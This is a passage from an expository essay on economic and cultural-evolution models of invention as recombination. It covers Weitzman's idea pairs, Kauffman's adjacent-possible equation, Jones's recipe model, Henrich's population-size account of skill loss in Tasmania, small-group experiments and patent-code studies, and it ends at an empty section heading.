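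Because pairs multiply much faster than output, every growing society ends up in the bottom rows. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas". According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, his example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his search for a light-bulb filament. Anybody could have listed the materials, but testing them took a great deal of work.

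Tsur and Zemel's version lets people choose how much to spend on research. In this model, an economy with too little capital stagnates because research is never worthwhile, however many combinations are available.

The model fits the modern record less well. Its long-run growth rate rises with the size of the population, a feature Jones had already criticized in Romer's model. It also assumes that once pairs are plentiful, the cost of working out an idea stays constant, but Bloom and colleagues found that research has become steadily less productive.

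### Stepping stones

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) simulates invention using logic circuits, which turn some patterns of zeros and ones into others, whereas Weitzman counted ideas without specifying what they were. The program started with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together between two and twelve components at random and compared the result with a list of goals, such as adding two numbers. If a circuit came closer to a goal than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

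An 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers, is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs. Random wiring would almost never produce one directly, but the program built one within 64,000 steps with a short list of goals leading up to the adder.

Arthur and Polak then removed one goal, the full adder, which adds two digits and a carried digit, as in one column of a sum. Without it, the program didn't produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The program also did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size. A long and varied list of goals also slowed it, and some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder.

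A component had to be useful for something at the time, or the program would discard it before it could become part of anything more complex. Arthur and Polak see the same pattern in the history of radio. In 1912 engineers built the amplifier from the triode vacuum tube and other existing parts. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and engineers later used both in radio transmitters and receivers.

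The simulation's random wiring is weaker evidence that invention needs no genius than it first appears, because Arthur and Polak chose the goals, and they chose ones that build on each other. The program also had a table of correct answers, which the Wright brothers lacked for airplanes. By checking any circuit against the table, the program could detect when it was only partly right. It kept one circuit that got a single digit of the 2-bit sum wrong, and later fixed it by adding a few parts.

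### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. He and several colleagues turned the idea into an equation:

M(t + 1) = (1 − d) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M is the number of kinds of things, such as tools, and d is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and αᵢ is the chance that a combination of i things yields something new. The sum covers combinations of every size, and αᵢ is usually lower for larger combinations.

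In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) show how fast the number of things can grow through recombination. If nothing disappears and every combination works, 2 things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38.

When the chance of success is low, the explosion comes after a long quiet period. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) describes a model in which new things arrive at random, and the average wait for the next one is 1 divided by the total rate of success. Suppose again that there are two things at the start, and each possible combination succeeds at a rate of 1 percent per step. Two things make one combination, so the first new thing takes 100 steps on average. Three things make four combinations, so the second takes 25 steps. The third takes 9 and the fourth about 4. The infinitely many remaining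 waits add up to only about 3 steps, so the number of things becomes infinite after about 141 steps, more than two-thirds of which pass before anything new appears.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years and that a takeoff was certain to come somewhere eventually, so it required nothing special in eighteenth-century England. In their model, even rulers who seized inventions or killed inventors would have lowered the chance of success and so only delayed the takeoff.

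Explosion is certain only if existing things never disappear. When Steel and colleagues let them disappear, three of their ten simulated runs died out instead of exploding.

The fit to history is also weaker evidence than it looks. Koppl and colleagues adjusted their model to match world output since AD 1, which stays flat for centuries and then rises steeply. Kremer's model produces a similar curve from population growth. Steel and colleagues concede that the curve would also fit a model in which the rate of invention was low and constant until outside changes such as mass production raised it.

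A long period of steady growth would not count against the equation either. In one variant, Cortês and colleagues let single things give rise to improved versions of themselves. Growth is then almost perfectly exponential until the explosion, which comes without warning.

More direct evidence could come from counting kinds of goods. Koppl and colleagues' model starts in AD 1 with 50 or 88 kinds, but Steel and colleagues suggest that Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools three thousand years earlier. So M can't be a literal count of kinds of goods in the fitted model. The equation is hard to refute without an independent way to measure M.

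The equation fits the period since the takeoff less well. It implies that growth keeps accelerating, but American incomes have grown at a fairly steady rate for decades, so something must be limiting the combinations. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes models in which old components drop out of use, which prevents the explosion in some cases. Cortês and colleagues suggest that the number of inventors might limit how many inventions a society can generate and test, but they leave modelling this for future work.

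In the original equation, the number of people makes no difference to the rate of invention. Two societies with the same tools should therefore invent equally fast even if one has a hundred times as many people. Researchers can test this by comparing real populations.

### An urn with new colors

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues derived a very different prediction from the same idea of the adjacent possible. In their model, somebody draws colored balls from an urn. After each draw, the ball goes back with ρ extra copies, because people tend to return to what they already know. If its color has never been drawn before, ν + 1 balls in colors not yet in the urn go in as well, because one novelty makes others possible.

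When ρ is larger than ν, the number of different colors drawn after N draws grows as N^(ν/ρ). If ρ is 2 and ν is 1, the number grows as the square root of N, so a hundred times as many draws yields about ten times as many colors. New colors keep appearing, but less and less often. If ν is larger than ρ, new colors appear at a steady rate.

This result depends on the new colors. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older one, Hoppe's urn, in which one novelty does not help bring about another. In Hoppe's urn, the number of colors grows only with the logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase in draws adds the same number of new colors.

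Tria and colleagues found the predicted slowing growth in four data sets: words in texts, songs people played online, Wikipedia pages people edited, and tags people attached to photographs and web pages. Related novelties also came closer together in time than in randomly reshuffled data, as would be expected if one novelty leads to another. But most of these novelties were new only to a particular person or text, such as a song somebody hadn't played before. None of the data sets covers inventions, and Tria and colleagues say they left recombination in a "black box".

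Novelty slows down in the urn model but explodes in Kauffman's equation, partly because the urn model measures time in draws. If more people make more draws each year, novelties per year can rise even as each draw becomes less likely to produce one. With ρ = 2 and ν = 1, the urn behaves like the semi-endogenous growth model with λ = 1 and φ = −1, in which steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

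### The best recipe

Most combinations are useless. When Romer presented his calculations of how many there are, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most weren't like "chicken ice cream". *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) builds this objection into a growth model. In the model, each combination of ingredients is a recipe, its quality is a random draw, and people use only the best recipe anyone has found.

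If researchers have tested K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K, just as today has a 1 in K chance of being the hottest of K days. Improvements therefore get rarer. How large they are depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good recipes become scarce. In a thin-tailed distribution they become scarce very quickly. For example, suppose the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e^(−x). The best of K recipes will then have a quality of about z, where

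K × e^(−z) = 1, so z = log K

The best quality found rises with the natural logarithm of the number of recipes tested. Testing ten times as many recipes therefore adds only about 2.3 to the best quality, whether the number rises from ten to a hundred or from a billion to ten billion. If the number of tests grew by a fixed percentage each year, quality would rise by a constant absolute amount, so its percentage growth would fall toward zero.

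Combining ingredients restores the growth, because N ingredients make K = 2^N recipes and the logarithm of 2^N is about 0.69 × N. The last column of the table gives the exact average, which is slightly higher than log K.

| Ingredients (N) | Recipes (2^N) | Average quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 56.0 |

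Doubling the number of ingredients almost exactly doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, quality does too in the long run. In Jones's full model, researchers add the ingredients, so long-run growth again depends on growth in the number of researchers.

The result is sensitive to the shape of the tail, which nobody has measured directly.

| Distribution of quality | The best of 2^N recipes grows in line with | Long-run growth if N grows by 2% a year |
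|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (thicker tail) | e^√N | Ever faster |
| Exponential | N | 2% a year |
| Normal | √N | 1% a year |
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log N | Fades toward zero |

Jones's indirect evidence comes from patents. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum used a thick-tailed distribution, in which good ideas are large improvements and a constant flow of them is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, the tails are thin and each improvement is small, so steady growth needs more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. The increase favors Jones's model, though changes in patent law may account for part of it. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the evidence for recombination models in general as limited and often inconclusive.

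### Choosing what to test

The weakest part of Jones's model is its assumption that researchers can evaluate all the recipes a new ingredient makes possible, however many there are. Going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds 1.1 trillion recipes. On average, fewer than one of them will beat every recipe tested before it, and researchers have to find it among the rest. In Weitzman's model, testing is expensive, so the number of combinations stops mattering. Jones's assumption about testing is why combinations drive growth in his model.

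Jones replies that bad recipes may take almost no time to reject. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining most of the possibilities, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered an inventor's mind. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that each recipe's quality is an independent draw. A cook rejects chicken ice cream at once because they know something about chicken and about ice cream. If the draws were independent, the cook could infer nothing about the dish from its ingredients. Jones leaves the case of related recipes for later research.

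Two recent studies suggest that real combinations are not independent draws. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports that the number of record-breaking advances grows less than proportionally with the number of attempts, but faster than the logarithmic growth that independent draws from a fixed distribution would produce. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language surrounding two technologies becomes more similar years before they first appear together in a patent. This similarity could help inventors narrow their search for new combinations, but it wouldn't tell them which ones would be valuable.

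A simple calculation shows how much good judgment could help. Suppose a million possible combinations include 100 good ones, and a team can test a thousand. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.1 good combinations on average. If it can rule out 99 percent of the bad ones at a glance without losing any good ones, about 10,100 candidates remain, and a thousand tests will find about ten good ones. Without that judgment, it would take 99 teams, all testing different combinations, to find as many.

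The advantage of good judgment depends on testing being expensive. A team that could test all million combinations would find every good one without judgment, which is roughly why random wiring was good enough for Arthur and Polak's program. In Weitzman's model, better judgment would mean a higher c, the number of useful ideas per unit of spending once pairs are plentiful. Doubling c has the same immediate effect as doubling the research budget, so a society can substitute better judgment for more researchers, or vice versa.

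Adding teams helps less when they all judge candidates in the same way. Eleven teams could test all 10,100 candidates on the list, and a twelfth team using the same list would only repeat their work. If the shared judgment wrongly rules out some good combinations, even a thousand more teams will miss them. Somebody with a different background might find them, as when Laennec, who made flutes, put a tube to a patient's chest.

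## Group size, networks and cultural evolution, from 2004

Kremer's basic growth model assumes that people never forget how to make anything, but some societies have forgotten. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described Pacific islanders who had stopped making canoes, pottery, or bows and arrows. On the Torres Islands, in the far north of Vanuatu, he found people traveling on bamboo rafts too flimsy to leave the island group, although their ancestors must have arrived in something seaworthy. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that a small population can lose difficult skills even if everyone in it learns from the best person available.

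### The archery school

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, illustrates the idea with an archery school where a grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices. A typical novice reaches only about 30, but a few do much better, and the best becomes the next grandmaster. With Henrich's numbers, the best of 1,000 novices scores about 180 on average, so the school improves. If the class shrank to 10, the best novice would score about 88, and the best of that novice's own 10 students would score only about 25.

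In the general model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short by α, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. The spread of the results is β, which is large when learners make very different mistakes. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

With this curve, the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the population's mean. Someone who copies the best person ends up, on average, at −α + 0.577β relative to that person, where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. Adding these together gives the change in average skill per generation:

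change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill stays the same when this is zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577. The critical population size is therefore

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 7 and β is 1, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 people. About one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied, so in a population of that size, more than half of generations produce nobody who does. The gains in the other generations are just large enough to offset the losses.

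The table gives the change per generation for an easier and a harder skill as well, with β still at 1.

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α = 5) | α = 7 | Harder skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Critical size | 83 | 616 | 1,674 |

If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skills but start losing the hardest one. Variation in the results helps, because if everyone makes the same mistake, there is nobody better to copy next time.

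Doubling the population adds only 0.69β to the change in skill per generation, for the same reason that testing more recipes gave slowly growing returns in Jones's model. Above the critical size, though, skill improves forever, because α never rises. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2021), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, describe a later model by Alex Mesoudi in which complex skills take more effort to learn, so progress levels off. They give the example of mathematics students, who typically learn nothing developed after 1900 unless they take a doctorate.

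### Tasmania after the ice age

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, barbed spears, nets and sewn bark canoes.

The Tasmanians' ancestors had made some of the missing tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones at around the same time. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Yet their stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich's model allows for this, since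 a fall in population affects only the skills that are hardest to learn.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Men and women did different work, and children and old people were unlikely to take up new techniques, so Henrich estimates that about 800 people could learn any one skill. That is enough for a skill with an α of 7 but not for one with an α of 8. However, he did not measure α or β for any real tool, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

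Other researchers suggested that the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. One argued that grease and ochre protected skin from the weather better than clothing did, and another that seals and seabirds made fishing unnecessary. The archaeologist Everett Bassett doubted that Tasmanians had ever fished, because the fish bones could have come from seals' stomachs. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in the record long after fish bones stop. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read suggested that simple tools may have been adequate, because complex skills take a lot of practice and that time might be better spent on something else.

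Henrich answered that someone who has never seen a boomerang can't know whether learning to throw one is worth the trouble. He also compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is at least as cold and has similar food. Its people used bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had some contact with larger groups to the north.

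To separate the effects of climate and isolation, Henrich scored each society by adding up the parts in its most complex tools for getting food. Temperature explained half the variation in the scores. Three groups with weak outside connections scored well below the level expected for their climate.

| Group | Contact with others | Score | Predicted from temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | None for about 10,000 years | 7 | 27.4 |
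| Tiwi (islands off northern Australia) | Very little | 6 | 14.6 |
| Yahgan (islands of Tierra del Fuego) | Weak, through neighbors | 23 | 35 |

The people of Groote Eylandt, another island off northern Australia, had the same climate as the Tiwi but stayed in contact with the mainland, and their score was close to the prediction. This is the most useful comparison, because it keeps climate constant. The Andaman Islanders, who lived 80 miles from the Asian coast, are harder to explain because they scored above the prediction. Henrich suggests that they had contact with mainland Asia, but his evidence is a few mentions by medieval travelers and in early Chinese and Japanese writings, which he admits is "not much to go on".

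Chance might also have removed some tools, for example if the few people who made them died without teaching anyone. But the Tasmanians had thousands of years to reinvent warm clothing and fishing gear. Henrich thinks individuals may have done so repeatedly, only for the skills to disappear because too few people could copy them well. If so, a small population could make the same invention many times without these multiples appearing in the record. Having many people capable of making an invention would then help a society little unless it also had enough learners to keep it.

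### Do people copy the best?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that Henrich's result depends on how people learn. In simulations, skill was not linked to population size when everyone copied the most common behavior or when everyone learned only from a parent. When people copied someone at random, the link appeared only for a certain range of population sizes. Vaesen and colleagues cited studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mainly from their parents.

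Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the 2004 model had already covered this. If people copy the most skilled person only a fraction p of the time, and their parents otherwise, the formula becomes

change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same unless p is exactly zero. They also cited evidence that people learn from a parent first and later from someone better. Young Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

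This is a good reply to the claim that the model works only if everyone copies the best person, but the formula assumes that people lose no skill, on average, when they copy a parent. If they do lose skill, roughly 616 people must copy the best person to maintain a skill with an α of 7 and a β of 1. If one person in ten does so, the population must be about 6,000, which is more than Tasmania had.

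Vaesen and colleagues also questioned whether people who lose some skill would switch to simpler tools. They imagined a community that caught 100 fish a day with nets, then 90 after disease killed some of its members. It might keep using nets, practice more, or trade for food. This objection is reasonable if skill falls only once, but in Henrich's model it falls in every generation, so practice would have to lower α enough for the smaller population to maintain the skill.

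### Counting tools on islands

A direct test is to compare the number of tools in societies of different sizes. But it is hard to know whom each society learned from, since a small band on a continent may share ideas with thousands of other people. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reduced this problem by studying ten Pacific island societies as they were around the time of early European contact. They counted only tools for fishing and gathering seafood, so that differences between environments would matter less, and rated how much contact each society had with others.

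| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

A curve fitted to these figures implies about 21 percent more kinds of tools for each doubling of the population. Larger populations also tended to have tools with more parts. The evidence that contact helps is weaker. Yap and Chuuk, which had more contact than Manus, had more kinds of tools despite smaller populations. But the well-connected Trobriand Islands had fewer than Tikopia, whose population was much smaller and more isolated.

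Causation could also run the other way, as in Kremer's model, because better fishing tools can feed more people. A comparison of ten islands at one point in time can't separate the two effects.

Tests elsewhere have given mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex toolkits. Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of failing to find food usually predicts toolkits better than population size does. A later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), found that more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis. Read (2012) argued that even the Tasmanian and Pacific data do not support Henrich's model.

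Henrich and colleagues replied that most of the negative studies used the census population of groups that were in close contact with each other, whereas the model's N is the number of people who share information. This objection is fair, and it matters as much for modern countries as for foragers. But if researchers estimate N only after they have seen the tools, they can explain away any result. Testing the theory requires measures of contact that don't depend on the outcome, such as Kline and Boyd's ratings of contact.

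### Sources and levers

Muthukrishna and Henrich extended the model from the loss of skills to innovation in general. They name serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement as the main sources of new ideas. Serendipity includes useful mistakes in copying, like those in Henrich's model, and accidents that somebody notices. Charles Goodyear, for example, discovered vulcanized rubber when he accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove. He recognized what had happened because he already knew that a rubber company was struggling with material that melted. They give the incandescent light bulb as an example of incremental improvement, saying that at least 22 people invented one before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

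As with recombination, they rely on examples for the other two sources, and they don't measure how much each contributes. The categories also overlap. For example, Goodyear's discovery was an accident, but it also depended on combining rubber, heat and knowledge of an industrial problem.

The three factors that raise or lower the rate of innovation come from Henrich's formula. Sociality, the size and interconnectedness of the population a person can learn from, corresponds to N. Transmission fidelity is how accurately people copy, so higher fidelity means a lower α. Transmission variance, or β, is how much the copies differ. Writing and schools, for example, improve fidelity, while tolerance of unusual behavior increases variance. In a comparison of 68 countries, those where people's values and beliefs varied more also had more innovation, though richer countries may have more of both.

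Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated fidelity and recombination together. Their simulated culture started with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, it gained another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one, or lost one. A lower rate of loss represented more accurate copying. Small reductions in loss were enough for complex traits to build up, and combining traits mattered more than inventing new simple ones. Results were similar when they raised the limit of ten simple traits, which seems to favor combination.

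Muthukrishna and Henrich say less about why people would cooperate to use an innovation. In the same journal issue, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that innovations often require collective action, and that our ancestors were technically inventive partly because they were socially adaptable. A large hunting net, for example, is of little use unless several people help hold it and agree on how to share the catch. In a 2020 paper, Sterelny added that archaeologists mostly find tools that became widespread. If early human groups were hostile to their neighbors, as chimpanzee groups often are, a good idea could easily have died out where it began. A million years of nearly unchanged stone hand axes might therefore reflect poor relations between groups more than a lack of inventors.

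### Experiments with small groups

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net. Over repeated rounds, they made tools, received scores for them, and could look at how others in their group had made theirs. Larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved the tools more often, and were more likely to keep making both tools.

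Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) kept group size the same and varied how many people each participant could learn from. In their first experiment, 100 participants used unfamiliar image-editing software to recreate a picture. They worked in ten "generations", with five people per generation in each of two conditions. In one condition, participants could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in the other, from all five. Over the ten generations, performance improved a great deal with five teachers but not with one. By the end, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one. People with five teachers learned most from the best one but also borrowed techniques from the next best, so they were recombining as well as copying.

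The second experiment imitated Tasmania by starting with experts trained to tie complicated knots. Later generations lost skill in both conditions, but faster when each person had only one teacher. These results support the claim about connections more directly than evidence from toolkits does, because the researchers assigned people to conditions. But the five-teacher condition was a single interconnected population, so in that sense it gave only one result.

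Derex's and Muthukrishna's teams published their papers online on the same day, which Muthukrishna and Henrich jokingly call another case of simultaneous invention. Both teams were testing predictions from Henrich's model, so they had a common source, as Darwin and Wallace did.

Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result with paper planes. Their 543 participants either worked alone or could look at planes by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Planes flew farther over the generations when participants saw one person's planes, but not when they saw two or four people's. The larger sets included better planes, but participants seemed to have trouble identifying and copying the best ones, perhaps because they had too much to remember. People working alone improved about as much over repeated attempts as successive generations did when each participant saw one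 person's planes.

Muthukrishna and Henrich had noted that more teachers should make little difference on tasks people can work out for themselves. Anyone can throw a paper plane and see how far it goes, whereas a beginner may never find the right tool in image-editing software. That could explain why more teachers didn't help, but not why they made results worse. In Henrich's model, learners always find the best person to copy, but Fay's experiment shows that finding that person can get harder with more candidates.

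### When everyone copies the same person

Too much contact can also do harm even when everyone finds the best person. Suppose six people are trying to improve a tool. Method A scores 10 now and can never exceed 30. Method B scores 8 now but can reach 50, and a combination of the finished versions would reach 80. If everyone can see every score, they will all switch to A, and nobody will develop B far enough to discover its advantages. If the six work in separate groups, one group may persist with B because it doesn't know that A is ahead. To reach 80, the groups must work apart long enough to finish both methods, then meet and combine them.

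Derex and Boyd tested this in 2016 with a computer game in which groups of six combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Remedies could be developed along more than one line, and the best ones required products from different lines. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best, and the variety of remedies fell sharply. Partially connected groups of the same size kept more variety and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group made. The players and their effort were comparable, so the difference in results came from the pattern of contact.

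Groups have more to recombine when their ideas differ. Two groups with the same ten ideas have 45 pairs to try between them, whether or not they meet. If each group has ten different ideas, meeting raises the number of pairs from 90 to 190, and 100 of those combine an idea from each group. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) builds this into a model in which populations innovate separately and migrants then bring their ideas together. In the model, the number of cultural traits grows faster than logarithmically with population, so small changes in population can have large effects.

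Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, give the electric car as a real example of too much connection. Electric cars made up more than a third of American production in 1900, but they almost vanished after Henry Ford introduced the cheaper, longer-range Model T in 1908. They argue that the country had settled on an inferior technology because that technology improved first. That may be part of the reason, but the electric car also lacked a good battery, as Leonardo's airplane lacked an engine. More isolated carmakers might have kept making electric cars without improving them.

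Specialization can preserve variety inside a connected society. In a model by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, each person has a limited capacity for learning, so someone who studies ten subjects can learn only a tenth as much about each as a specialist can. Specialists therefore know more between them, but they have less in common and find it harder to work together. Larger populations can support more specialization. A small town may need a general doctor, while New York has enough patients for a doctor who treats one part of the kidney.

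The best level of connection probably depends on group size. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that corporate teams and laboratory groups easily become too connected, while in cities and countries most people never meet, so more contact should still help. Muthukrishna and Henrich likewise expect human society to go on benefiting from more connections, though neither paper measures how far any country is from the best level. The share of people who know each other may also be the wrong measure, because a million strangers who all follow the same popular tutorial can lose variety just as six people in a laboratory do.

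### Knowing what a stone is for

Models in this tradition often treat new ideas as random variations, some of which are useful. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) tested how much semantic knowledge contributes to innovation. Semantic knowledge is what people know about things and their uses, such as that sharp stones cut. The study's 1,243 participants tried to make new items by combining up to three items they already had. Ten items allow 285 combinations, and each success adds another item.

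Some participants saw pictures of familiar objects, such as a stone or a branch. Others saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked. Participants worked alone or in groups of six whose members could see each other's successes. Groups that saw pictures discovered about 73 percent more distinct items than groups that saw symbols. Groups that saw symbols discovered about as many distinct items as groups of computer programs that chose combinations at random.

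Knowledge and social learning strengthened each other. Pictures helped groups more when members looked at each other's work more often, perhaps because each successful combination suggested others like it. In Yaman and colleagues' simulations, populations with both knowledge and social learning discovered about twice as many items as those with social learning alone. The experiment also supports Henrich's assumption about whom people copy. When participants chose to look at somebody else's work, they picked the group's top scorer more than 60 percent of the time.

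The task favored people with ordinary knowledge, because its designers chose combinations that make sense, such as a stone and a handle for an axe. In a field where the best combination looks absurd, the same knowledge might lead people away from it. With pictures, participants preferred to combine items with quite different meanings, which most successful combinations also required.

Individual judgment matters more in these results than in Henrich's model, but they don't show that innovation depends on rare talent. Most people know that stones cut and branches make handles, and they learned much of this from others. When symbols replaced the pictures, so that people couldn't use this knowledge, those working alone did no better than the random programs.

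## Evidence from patents, citations and social contact

The designers of Yaman and colleagues' game decided in advance which combinations would work. Nobody decides this outside the laboratory, but patents and scientific papers form a long record of what people chose to combine, which researchers have searched for signs of recombination. Researchers have also studied events that brought people together or kept them apart, such as the closing of American saloons, to test whether contact makes people more inventive.

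### Two centuries of patent codes

The US Patent Office used to sort inventions with about 161,000 technology codes, one of which covered high-temperature superconductors in measuring and testing. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treated each code as a component and each patent as a combination of components. If one patent has codes A and B, a later patent with the same codes reuses that combination. The first patent to combine A with an existing code C makes a new combination, and the first patent with a given code adds a new component.

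Of all patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77 percent had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12 percent at the end of the period. About 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination and 40 percent reused an old one, and these shares hardly changed in two centuries. The number of new components grew as fast as the number of patents until about 1870, but then its growth slowed sharply, and inventors have since worked mostly with existing components.

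The 40 percent is the more surprising figure, because inventors choosing at random from so many codes would almost never hit on the same combination twice. Real inventors evidently use only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and much of what they combine is closely related. For example, the patent on recombinant DNA, a founding technique of genetic engineering, has 24 codes, but 20 of them come from the same broad class.

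These results fit Weitzman's model better than Kauffman's equation. The number of possible combinations became astronomically large, but new combinations grew only in line with patents, as they would if the work of developing ideas were the limit. However, each patent can add at most one combination to the count, so the count could never have exceeded the number of patents. The share of patents that introduce a new combination is more informative, because it should fall if inventors are running out of combinations, and it hasn't. But patents now have more codes than they used to, and a longer list of codes is more likely to be unique, which may have kept the share from falling.

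### What the codes leave out

Patent examiners assign the codes to make earlier patents easy to find. They code only the parts that make an invention new, so a patent with a single code may describe a machine with dozens of old parts. When the patent office creates a code, it also adds it to older patents that fit. This keeps the system consistent, but it may exaggerate the slowdown in new components, because a code created in 1990 counts as old if a patent from 1880 fits it.

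An early radar patent shows how little patent codes reveal about an inventor's thinking. *How Social Structure Drives Innovation* (Posch, Schulz and Henrich, 2024) describes how Leo Young and the physicist Albert Taylor were sending a radio signal across the Potomac River in the early 1920s when a passing ship suddenly doubled its volume. About eight years later another radio engineer, Lawrence Hyland, noticed that his own signal changed whenever a plane flew over, and asked Young, who recognized the effect. The three men filed a patent in 1933. It received two existing codes and two new ones, from which nobody could reconstruct the role of the ship, the planes or the conversation.

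Computer programs allow a more direct check, because anyone can see which lines a programmer copied. Posch and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Miu and others of programming contests held over 14 years, in which entrants could read each other's work. Most entries copied the leading program and added pieces from other entries. This recombination produced most of the gradual improvement. The evidence is good, but it comes from contests with a fixed goal and a score for every entry. Posch and colleagues also cite the philosopher Paul Thagard, who examined lists of the 100 greatest inventions and 100 greatest discoveries and found that every one was a recombination. We can learn very little from that result, because nothing on the lists failed his test.

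### Unfamiliar combinations

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, found that experimenting with new components and new combinations leads to inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness.

Greater variation can outweigh a lower average if people keep only the best result. Suppose the quality of familiar combinations is normally distributed with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and that of unfamiliar ones with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. An inventor with a single attempt should choose a familiar combination. With four attempts, the best result averages about 12 either way. With a hundred, the best familiar combination averages about 15 and the best unfamiliar one about 18. A large population can therefore gain from risks that would be a poor bet for each of its members, if the successes spread.

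Brian Uzzi and colleagues found something similar in science in 2013. They counted how often pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, and compared this with how often each pair would appear together by chance. Papers with mostly conventional pairings and a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. Perhaps an unusual idea is easier to use when most of the work around it is familiar. Good scientists may also read more widely, in which case their ability would explain both the unusual references and the citations.

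### Do neighbors learn from each other?

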